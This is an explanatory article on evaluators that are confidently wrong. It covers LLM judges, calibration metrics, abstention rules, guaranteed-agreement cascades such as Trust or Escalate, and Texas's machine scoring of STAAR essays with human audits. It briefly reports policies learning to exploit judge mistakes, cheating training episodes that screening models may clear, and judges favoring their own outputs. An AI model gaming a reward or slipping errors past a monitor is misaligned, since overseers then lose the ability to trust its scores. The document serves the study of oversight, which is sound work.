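# How oversight pipelines should treat an evaluator that is confidently wrong

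## What it means for an evaluator to be confidently wrong

An evaluator is any model or person whose verdict on an AI system's output helps to train the system, score it or clear it for release. Much recent research concerns large language models in this role, under the name "LLM-as-a-judge". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and a context (instructions, criteria, examples) and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a preference.

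Many evaluators attach a confidence level to each verdict. A pipeline, meaning the steps that turn verdicts into training updates, scores and decisions, can accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for review. Reviewers can then catch errors made with low confidence, but the pipeline accepts confident errors without review.

### Where evaluators act

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that supplies the scores is called a reward model. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version for factual questions, in which GPT-4o compares each answer with the correct one. The policy earns a reward of 1 if GPT-4o outputs the label for "correct" and 0 otherwise. The paper warns that weaker judges may pass wrong answers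 that are excessively long, and that training then teaches the policy to exploit the mistake.

The same paper uses GPT-4o to grade answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, so a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently could raise both the reward and the test score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) takes the reward from a small judge (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B) and uses a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, only for testing. This separation helps, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B belong to the same model family and may well make some of the same errors.

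Evaluators also inform decisions about release. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. For each model compared, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions of simulated scenarios, and a separate judge, the earlier Claude Mythos 5, scored the behavior on several dozen dimensions. Another Claude model screened training episodes for cheating and found that about 0.06% of episodes in a large family of coding tasks had earned reward by cheating. That figure leaves out any such episode that the screening model confidently cleared.

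### Where the confidence comes from

A language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) from a probability distribution. When the verdict is a plain "yes" or "no", a developer with access to those probabilities can calculate the judge's confidence by adding up the probabilities of every spelling of the verdict. A developer without access can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number along with its verdict, or run the judge several times and take the share of runs that agree with the majority.

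*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence, token-based confidence and agreement across five repeated runs. It tested seven models of 4 billion to 120 billion parameters on students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. Of the stated and token-based confidence scores, 86% were above 0.8, and all five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases. Yet the majority verdicts were right only about 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset and the size of the model. Since more than a fifth of the verdicts were wrong and the runs disagreed on only about a tenth of the answers, roughly half or more of the wrong verdicts must have been unanimous.

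An evaluator's confidence can also depend on whose answer it is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a cluster of wrong answers in which models had almost no confidence when a user supplied them, but up to 60% confidence when the answers were presented as the models' own. Anthropic found a milder effect in grading, where Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient toward transcripts when the prompt named Claude as their author.

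### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts stated at 0.8 are right. They should also rank verdicts correctly, with right verdicts scoring higher than wrong ones. An evaluator's scores can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts. It states 0.9 confidence in six, five of which are right, and 0.6 confidence in the other four, two of which are right. Four standard measures describe how well its stated confidence reflects whether its verdicts are right.

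*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of verdicts:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.067 (five sixths against 0.9) and 0.1 (one half against 0.6). Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08.

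The *Brier score* is the mean of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, a right verdict has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. The squared errors of the ten verdicts add up to 1.90, for a score of 0.19, and one confident error accounts for more than two fifths of the total.

*Log loss* is $-\ln p$ for a right verdict and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. At 0.9 these penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, and the average over the ten verdicts is 0.57. The Brier penalty for a single verdict is at most 1, but log loss has no upper limit, and a wrong verdict at 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9.

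*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in ten pairs, the wrong verdict has it in two, and nine are ties, so AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69.

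Now keep the same ten verdicts and change only the numbers that the judge attaches to them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for six, 0.6 for four | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 for the six, 0.95 for the four | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Inflating the scores ruins their calibration but doesn't change their ranking. Scoring every verdict 0.7 gives perfect calibration, because 0.7 is the judge's overall accuracy, but is useless for deciding which verdicts to review. The Brier score combines the two properties. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) splits it into reliability (the squared calibration error), minus resolution (how far accuracy in each bin departs from overall accuracy), plus uncertainty (which depends only on how often the judge is right). For the first row,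 this gives 0.007 − 0.027 + 0.21 = 0.19.

Real models can also be overconfident while still ranking cases better than chance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to settle, and then attempt them. On the 87 conjectures that were valid and still open, its average forecast was 0.617, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored. The forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. It was predicting its own success rather than grading, but the same limit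 applies to an evaluator's confidence, which can help reviewers decide what to check first but doesn't justify accepting anything unchecked.

Judges have trouble with both calibration and ranking. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses, one correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, with an ECE of 0.39 for its stated confidence. DeepSeek-R1-0528 did much better, with 76.9% right and an ECE of 0.12. In the grading experiments of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, stated confidence had the best calibration, with an average ECE of 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement between runs and 0.235 for token probability. Ranking was poor throughout, with AUROC, averaged over models of similar size, between 0.54 and 0.66.

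Using a newer or more accurate model does not reliably prevent confident errors. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration could get worse even as neural networks made fewer errors. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Five of them had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence because the two models tie at 0.103 to three decimals. The spread in scores is stronger evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models tested, scored 0.367.

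"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) recommended temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. For yes/no verdicts, this reduces inflated confidence but doesn't change which verdicts are more confident than others, so a wrong verdict that was more confident than a right one remains so.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide confident errors because it averages verdicts within each confidence bin. Suppose half of an evaluator's verdicts have a confidence of 0.91 and are always right, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 90% of the time. Both halves fall into the usual top bin, from 0.9 to 1, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. ECE is therefore zero, even though the verdicts at 0.99 are wrong ten times as often as their confidence implies.

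### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes known unknowns, which are errors a model makes with low confidence, from unknown unknowns, which are errors it makes with high confidence. Plainer names are hesitant errors and confident errors.

Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Color perfectly separates the two classes in those pictures, so the classifier may learn to rely on color alone. If it does, it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence, and it will repeat the error on other white dogs. They expect confident errors from biased training data to cluster in this way, which makes it feasible to search for them, but the search needs an outside source of true labels.

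A confidence threshold can catch only hesitant errors, because a confident error is by definition one that lies above the threshold. Raising the threshold turns some confident errors into hesitant ones, but it also reduces coverage, the share of cases that the evaluator decides itself, sometimes sharply. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues required that no more than 5% of accepted grades be wrong, the grader decided only 19.5% of the cases even with the best combination of model and dataset.

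Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the confidence signal ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones among the confident verdicts, and some signals fail completely at this. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tested whether various scores could distinguish correct answers from confidently wrong ones for which no sampled attempt had come near the truth. Scores that count votes across samples performed at chance in every setting. Stated confidence and two scores computed from the reasoning text did better, with AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. One signal may therefore help detect errors that another misses. Similarly, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that stated and token-based confidence were miscalibrated mostly in the high-confidence region, while a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, stayed close to calibrated.

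Another approach is to examine the input instead of the verdict. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases near the boundary between two answers, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. The white dog calls for novelty rejection. A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs cannot detect that a picture is unusual, so the novelty check has to be a separate component.

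Few of the usual measures count confident errors directly. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) proposes measuring the share of all cases in which the answer is wrong and the stated confidence is at least 9 out of 10. On the paper's legal questions, this share was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. ChatGPT also had the highest average confidence of the three, 9.4 out of 10, but high confidence does little harm in an evaluator that is usually right.

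### When to accept a verdict: Chow's rule

Selective prediction means accepting a model's answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstaining or passing the case on. The right threshold follows from two costs. Let a review cost $c$ and an accepted error cost $L$, and assume for the moment that reviewers are always right. If a verdict is right with probability $p$, accepting it costs $(1-p)L$ on average and reviewing it costs $c$. Accepting is at least as good when

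$$(1-p)L \le c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge 1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule, which *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970 and applies to tests that penalize language models for wrong answers. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. On average, answering then scores at least as well as abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is at least the threshold $t$. The penalty is 3 for a threshold of 0.75 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

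The rule considers only whether a confidence score is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold at 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Miscalibration therefore does harm only when it puts a verdict on the wrong side of the threshold.

Suppose a review costs $1 and an accepted error costs $20. Accepting a verdict without review is then cheaper only if the verdict has more than a 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 chance of being right. The pipeline accepts a verdict with a stated confidence of 0.97 because the expected cost of accepting it appears to be 0.03 × $20 = $0.60, less than the cost of a review. But if verdicts stated at 0.97 are right only 90% of the time, the expected cost is 0.10 × $20 = $2, and review was the better choice. Over a thousand such verdicts,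 accepting them all costs about $2,000 instead of the predicted $600, while reviewing them all would have cost $1,000.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong 2% of the time, the expected cost of a review rises to 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the threshold drops to 0.93. The verdicts in the example still belong in review, but by a smaller margin.

The arithmetic is sound in both versions, but the input is wrong. Chow's analysis takes the probabilities as given. Hendrickx and colleagues note that in practice they have to be derived from the model, and the rule works only as well as that estimate. If a verdict is stated at 0.97 and the true figure is 0.90, the error can't be detected from the verdict alone.

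### What makes the error visible

Only a check outside the evaluator can reveal a confident error. A person can regrade the case, a second model can judge it, or someone can compare the verdict with a reference label, the answer on file. Any of these checks can also be wrong. The check has to include verdicts above the confidence threshold, because reviewers who see only low-confidence cases will never see a confident error. A random audit includes them because it samples verdicts regardless of confidence. In the example, an audit of a hundred verdicts stated at 0.97 would find about ten errors, while the stated confidence predicts three. Such a sample can also support a statistical guarantee about the errors above a threshold.

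Once a check has exposed confident errors, a pipeline has four possible responses:

- **Reweight:** change how much the verdict, or others like it, counts in training.
- **Retrain:** use the error as a new example to correct the evaluator.
- **Flag:** send the case, and cases that resemble it, to a person or a stronger evaluator.
- **Distrust:** discount the evaluator's confidence, narrow the range of cases that it decides, or stop using it.

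## Trust or Escalate: accepting a judge's verdicts above a confidence threshold

Chow's rule works only if the judge's confidence is an accurate probability. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) drops that requirement. Its method uses confidence only to rank verdicts, and measures the error rate above each threshold on cases that people have already judged. The user chooses how much disagreement with people to tolerate, and the method looks for the lowest threshold that stays within that limit.

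The judge picks the better of two responses to a query. A verdict counts as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators.

### From confidence to a threshold

The method estimates confidence using *simulated annotators*. It gives the judge the same case five times, each time after five sample preferences from a different human annotator. It then averages the judge's probability for each response over the five runs and uses the higher average as the confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, the confidence falls toward 0.5.

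On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, this cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217, for plain token probability, to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Little of that gain seems to come from imitating real people, since ECE was still 0.113 and AUROC 0.705 when Jung and colleagues replaced the sample preferences with coin flips. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, coin flips again gave most of the calibration gain but almost none of the ranking gain, so the real preferences matter for ranking there.

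The next ingredient is a calibration set, usually 500 cases with human preferences. For each candidate threshold, let $n$ be the number of calibration cases that reach it and $k$ the number of those on which judge and people disagree. The observed rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound instead. The bound is the largest true rate $R$ at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would still occur with probability at least $\delta$:

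$$\hat R^{+}=\sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge \delta\}$$

With 18 disagreements in 300 accepted cases (6%) and $\delta=0.1$, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 8.2%, so the threshold passes a 10% limit. If the true rate were 8.2%, the expected number of disagreements would be 24.6, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.082 × 0.918) = 4.75. A count of 18 or fewer (18.5, with the usual half-unit correction) is 1.28 standard deviations below that mean, which happens about one time in ten, matching $\delta$.

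Three disagreements in 50 cases is also a 6% rate, but the bound is then 12.9%, so the threshold fails. With fewer than 22 accepted cases, a threshold can't pass even with no disagreements.

Testing many thresholds on the same data makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Jung and colleagues therefore use *fixed-sequence testing*. They start at the highest threshold, such as 0.999, move down until the bound exceeds the limit, and keep the last threshold that passed. Because the first failure ends the search, each test can use the full $\delta$, whereas the simpler Bonferroni correction would divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the judge then disagrees with people on at most the chosen share of accepted verdicts.

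Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge, whose own threshold is calibrated only on the cases the weaker judge left undecided. The main experiments use Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, and cases below GPT-4-turbo's threshold stay undecided. Each judge is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/3$, so the three add up to at most $\delta$. At $\delta/3$, the bound for 18 disagreements in 300 cases rises to about 9.1%.

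### Agreement, coverage and cost

Jung and colleagues ran each experiment on 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. With $\delta=0.1$, at least 90% of the splits should reach the target.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that reached the target | Accepted verdicts that came from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
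| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

ChatArena contains real conversations with chatbots. Auto-J is a curated test for judges, on which GPT-4 alone agreed with people only 63.2% of the time.

The upper bound makes a large difference. On TL;DR, GPT-4 with a threshold that kept only the *observed* disagreement below 10% had similar coverage, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. Using GPT-4's confidence unadjusted and accepting every verdict above 0.9 met the target in 42.0%.

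The savings from a cascade depend on its setup and on whether human time is counted. For an 80% target on ChatArena, a cascade with one prompt per judge cost 21.5% as much as sending every case to GPT-4, and a cascade without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much. These figures leave out the human time needed to settle the cases the cascades left undecided, which were 22.4% and 31.7% of the total, respectively. With five simulated annotators and an 85% target, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as one GPT-4 call per case. Using a single prompt instead cut the cost to 0.66 times that baseline and lowered coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%, so the extra prompts don't seem worth their cost.

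*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later method, accepts more verdicts in exchange for a weaker guarantee. It shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averages the two probabilities, so a judge that always favors the first response ends up near 0.5. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, this gave an AUROC of 0.777 with two prompts, against 0.600 for simulated annotators with five.

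SCOPE also has a looser test for thresholds. With a 10% limit and 300 accepted calibration cases, it allows 29 errors, while the binomial bound allows 22. But SCOPE keeps the error rate below 10% only on average over many calibration sets. In the experiments that average was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual calibrations must have exceeded the limit.

### A budget for confident errors

The guarantee allows a set rate of confident errors. With a 90% agreement target, 10,000 accepted verdicts may include 1,000 wrong ones. Up to one calibration in ten may result in more, and the user can't tell from the calibration set whether theirs is one of them.

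The budget limits only the total number of errors. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 verdicts compare code and the rest compare ordinary conversation. The judge could be wrong on 800 of the code comparisons (40%) and 200 of the others (2.5%) and still meet the target. A developer who used the code verdicts for training would then be relying on a judge only slightly better than a coin flip. Calibrating each group separately would solve this, but only for groups that someone has thought to define, and each group needs enough labeled cases.

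A verdict counts as "wrong" here when it disagrees with people. Human annotators agreed with one another more on the accepted ChatArena cases (90.2%) than on the rejected ones (81.5%), which suggests that the judge tends to abstain where people find the choice hard. But people can share a judge's mistakes. In one published example, the question is who Nikola Tesla was. The first answer says only that he was a great electrical engineer. The second is longer, calls Tesla "she" and credits her with discovering alternating current. Mistral-7B was confident enough to decide the case itself and chose the second answer. The verdict counts as correct because every annotator chose that answer too.

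### When the most confident verdicts are not the safest

Jung and colleagues search from the top down because they expect the risk of disagreement to fall as confidence rises, an assumption called monotonicity. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for GPT-4 on the earlier paper's data and on 500 more examples from AlpacaEval. Agreement with people did not rise steadily with confidence, whether confidence came from token probabilities or from simulated annotators.

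If six of the 18 disagreements in the earlier example of 300 cases are among the 40 most confident verdicts, a first threshold that accepts only those 40 has a disagreement rate of 15% and fails. The search then stops and the pipeline accepts none of the judge's verdicts, even though a threshold that accepted all 300 would have passed.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the framework behind the threshold search, proves that any testing order is valid if the user fixes it without looking at the calibration data. A bad order reduces coverage, but the limit on disagreement still holds. Jin and colleagues therefore overstate the role of monotonicity when they write that the guarantee relies on it.

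The search can also start from several points, with $\delta$ divided among them. In the example, a second starting point at the threshold that accepts all 300 cases would have a bound of about 8.8%, so the judge could decide every case. Overall disagreement would then be within the limit even though the 40 most confident verdicts were wrong 15% of the time.

Better ranking still helps because it raises coverage. Jin and colleagues train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities after seeing every possible selection of each simulated annotator's examples, or 155 numbers for five annotators with five examples each. They train the network on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and penalize the network unless it scores the first higher by a margin $\gamma$.

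A wide margin is hard to achieve on noisy data, while a narrow one gives less assurance that the ranking will carry over to new cases. The method therefore adjusts the margin during training, by minimizing a smooth version of

$$\widehat{RK}_\gamma(\theta)+\beta\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_l \lVert W_l\rVert_F^2}}{\gamma}.$$

The first term is the share of pairs that the network, with parameters $\theta$, fails to separate by the margin. The second term grows with the size of the network's weights $W_l$ and shrinks as the margin widens, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

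For Llama3-70B on AlpacaEval, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 38.4% with simulated annotators to 27.8% with a network trained with the adaptive margin. A network trained without the margin reached 32.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from training a network rather than from the margin. The next table shows how the better ranking affected a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B with an 85% target.

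| Dataset | Coverage, simulated annotators | Coverage, learned score | Splits on target, simulated annotators | Splits on target, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 38.4% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 56.4% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 47.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 36.9% | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The learned score improves every figure, but the two datasets that fell short of the promised 90% of splits still do. In a second cascade, which starts with Mistral-7B, neither score reaches 90% on any dataset. The network also needs about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset.

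These misses are puzzling because random splits draw calibration and test cases from the same pool, so in theory at least 90% of calibrations should keep the true disagreement rate within the limit, however badly the confidence ranks cases. Noise in the test sets may explain part of the gap, since a split fails whenever the measured agreement falls below 85%. Where the threshold search starts could also matter. The highest thresholds often accept too few cases to pass, and the proof no longer holds if a developer uses the calibration data to choose a lower start. Jin and colleagues don't isolate the cause. Developers would do well to check the success rate on their own held-out data before relying on the theorem.

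Higher confidence is also a less reliable sign of higher agreement when the judge has to choose among many responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of confidence thresholds and counts how often the higher one has the lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of threshold pairs with five candidate responses and 34% with twenty. The paper's remedy is to draw up a shortlist that probably contains people's favorite, then have the judge pick from it or abstain. Within the shortlist, the rate for twenty candidates was 2%. If each stage is reliable 95% of the time, the guaranteed agreement is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, provided that the shortlist does not miss the favorite more often when the judge's confidence is high.

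### TH-Score and a judge of judges

Tian and colleagues approach overconfidence from the measurement side. Their TH-Score considers only verdicts with confidence above 0.9 or below 0.1:

$$\text{TH-Score}=\left(e^{\,\text{accuracy}-0.5}-1\right)\times\text{percentage}$$

Here accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right, and percentage is their share of all verdicts. On the JudgeBench pairs, 38.0% of GPT-4.1's verdicts fell in this range and 83.5% of those were right, which gives a score of 15.1. Mistral-Nemo had 88.9% of its verdicts there and was right on only 19.6% of them, for a score of −23.3. (The paper prints values half this size, and its tables disagree on the scores of some other models, so the formula is a safer guide than the published ranking.)

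A drawback of TH-Score is that it can be higher for a judge that makes more confident errors, because it rewards coverage as well as accuracy. Suppose one judge is highly confident on half of its cases and right on 90% of those, while another is highly confident on 80% of its cases and right on 80% of those. The second scores higher, 28.0 against 24.6, even though confident errors make up 16% of all its cases, compared with 5% for the first.

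The same paper proposes an ensemble called LLM-as-a-Fuser, in which one model reads the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several judges and makes the final decision. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 0.064, compared with 77.4% and 0.118 for the same model judging alone. A simple majority vote reached 80.0% accuracy. The fuser overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times.

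Whether this helps depends on the fuser. As a fuser, GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly six times and wrongly 112 times, which left accuracy at 49.7%, no better than GPT-4o alone. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was less accurate as a fuser (68.6%) than as a single judge (76.9%). A developer would therefore have to test a fuser on labeled cases before letting it overrule other judges.

### When the cases change after calibration

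The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and then judging responses from others. More than 90% of the splits still reached their targets, though coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is encouraging for a pipeline that has to judge a new model, but the conversations still came from the same dataset. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one judge calibration across models can distort estimates of their accuracy, and can distort comparisons between models even more.

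Changing the task does more damage. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) calibrated eight judges on one kind of task and tested them on another, for 336 combinations in all. For each verdict, the method gives a set containing "right", "wrong" or both, depending on which it cannot rule out. The set should include the truth at least 90% of the time. Without a correction for the change of task, it did so 88.2% of the time on average, and 128 of the 336 combinations fell below 90%, some of them probably by chance.

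Other statistical guarantees fail in a similar way. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), fixed thresholds missed their error target in 15 of 25 tests that simulated change over time, and in 14 of 16 runs on a different dataset. Adjusting the threshold during the test reduced the misses to 1 of the 25 tests over time, but did not reduce them on the different dataset. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed-sequence testing to models that choose from a list of options, then changed the topics, the options or the frequency of the correct answers. When the confidence score was the model's highest probability, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. When it was a score trained to predict errors, partly on shifted data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 tests.

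Some changes can be detected without new labels. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers in the latest 50 cases with the usual mix, and detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each answer was correct. But this check would miss new confident errors that don't change the judge's mix of verdicts.

No method that lacks labels from the new cases can fully solve the problem. Shihab and Afrin prove that if the relation between cases and correct verdicts can change in any way, a method that keeps the 90% guarantee must leave an average of at least 1.8 of the two possibilities open, so it effectively abstains on most cases. Their own correction, which assumes a more limited change, raised the average to 96.2% and cut the shortfalls from 128 to 48, but left 1.87 possibilities open. Tuning a simpler correction with 60 labels from the new task cut the shortfalls to 11 but left 1.92 possibilities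 open, so the judge still settled few cases by itself.

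## Texas school tests: sending doubtful machine scores, and a random sample, to people

A running pipeline can get labels for new cases by sending some to people. Texas does this on a large scale with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which students take every year from third grade through high school. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has graded most of the written answers in English, and people have graded the rest.

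The state began using the scoring engine after a 2023 redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written questions. The Texas Tribune reported that machine scoring would save $15 million to $20 million a year and cut the number of temporary scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000.

### Three routes to a human scorer

Cambium Assessment, a testing company, trains the engine, which is not a chatbot, to predict the score a person would give from features such as grammar, sentence variety and meaning. According to the Tribune, Cambium first trained it on 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. Cambium later retrains the engine on human scores from the current test and rescores every response.

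Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least 25% of responses then go to people, whose scores replace the engine's. A response can get there in three ways:

- **Low confidence.** A second statistical model estimates the chance that the engine's score matches a person's. The least confident tenth of responses go to people. Many of them lie on the border between two scores.
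- **Unusual features.** The response uses words the engine has not met before, or its score looks odd, such as a high score for a very short essay.
- **Chance.** About one response in ten goes to a person whatever the engine's confidence.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from that spring's reading and language arts tests. The scoring engine alone scored 71.8% of them. The rest went to people, 16.4% because the engine had low confidence in its score, 9.6% because they were selected at random, and 2.3% because they had unusual features. The low-confidence share is above 10% because the engine could flag an answer before or after it was retrained.

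The table gives exact agreement, averaged over questions. Short answers are worth up to one or two points. An essay's ideas score is the sum of two readers' marks and runs from 0 to 6, so exact agreement is harder.

| Route | Engine and person, short answers | Two people, short answers | Engine and people, essay ideas | Essay ideas, two or more points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 87.1% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 9.7% |
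| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% | 38.4% | 17.8% |

Low-confidence answers are harder for both the engine and people to score, but the engine's agreement drops by about 15 percentage points and people's by only 6. The confidence model therefore finds answers where human scoring helps.

The benefit of human review varies by question because the threshold sets a quota for review rather than a limit on errors. On one ninth-grade question, the engine matched people on 95.1% of its low-confidence answers, so most of those reviews changed nothing. On one tenth-grade question, it matched them on only 59.6%, so the next tenth of answers might have deserved review too. Jung and colleagues' method would set each question's cutoff according to how often the engine and people disagreed.

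Among the unusual responses, experts gave zeros to 97–100% of those with unfamiliar vocabulary, and the agency is considering whether to stop sending these to people. Essays with odd machine scores, however, received marks across the whole range.

### What the random sample can show

Only the random route checks confident scores as often as they occur, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how often people would score those answers differently. About 19% of the short answers eligible for the random sample had low-confidence scores. If the engine matched people on 72.5% of those and on 87.1% overall, it must have matched them on about 90% of the confident ones. The engine alone scored about 4.6 million short answers with confidence. At that rate, a person would have given a different score on more than 400,000 of them.

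Many of these differences are matters of judgment. By the same calculation, two people agree on about 86% of the confident answers, a lower rate than the engine's agreement with the human score. This comparison slightly overstates the engine's advantage, because the agency compares the engine's score with a final human score that an expert may have corrected, but compares the two people's scores before any correction.

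Cambium also used about 29% of the randomly chosen short answers to retrain and check the engine, which could inflate agreement. Agreement was 87.8% on answers held back from training, so there is no sign of a large effect. But this check is weaker than it looks because the retraining data came mainly from answers on which two people had already agreed.

The random sample also excludes essays that the engine automatically scores as zero. These are blank responses, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays in which 80% of the text matches the passage or the question. About a tenth of all essays, some 320,000, got an automatic zero, and none of these go to people. Random selection sent 9.0% of all essays to people, which fits a 10% sample of the remaining 90%. Most automatic zeros are surely right, but if the copying rule misfires, only a complaint will reveal the error.

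### Zeros, rescoring requests and a teacher in Massachusetts

The first dispute arose after the December 2023 tests, when the superintendent of the Lewisville district reported a "drastic increase" in zeros on written answers and could not tell whether the questions or the engine had caused it. Zeros also rose statewide. The agency told the Tribune that only missing answers had earned zeros a year earlier, but the new rubric also gave zeros to answers without structure or evidence. It added that many students who test in December are retaking the test after a low score.

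The random sample from the following spring supports the agency. Averaged over the eight essay questions, people gave 28.6% of essays a zero for ideas, and the engine gave a zero to 24.6% of the same essays. People scored more harshly than the engine in every grade. The sample doesn't settle what happened in December, and it leaves out the automatic zeros, but if the engine generally gave too many zeros, that would have shown up here.

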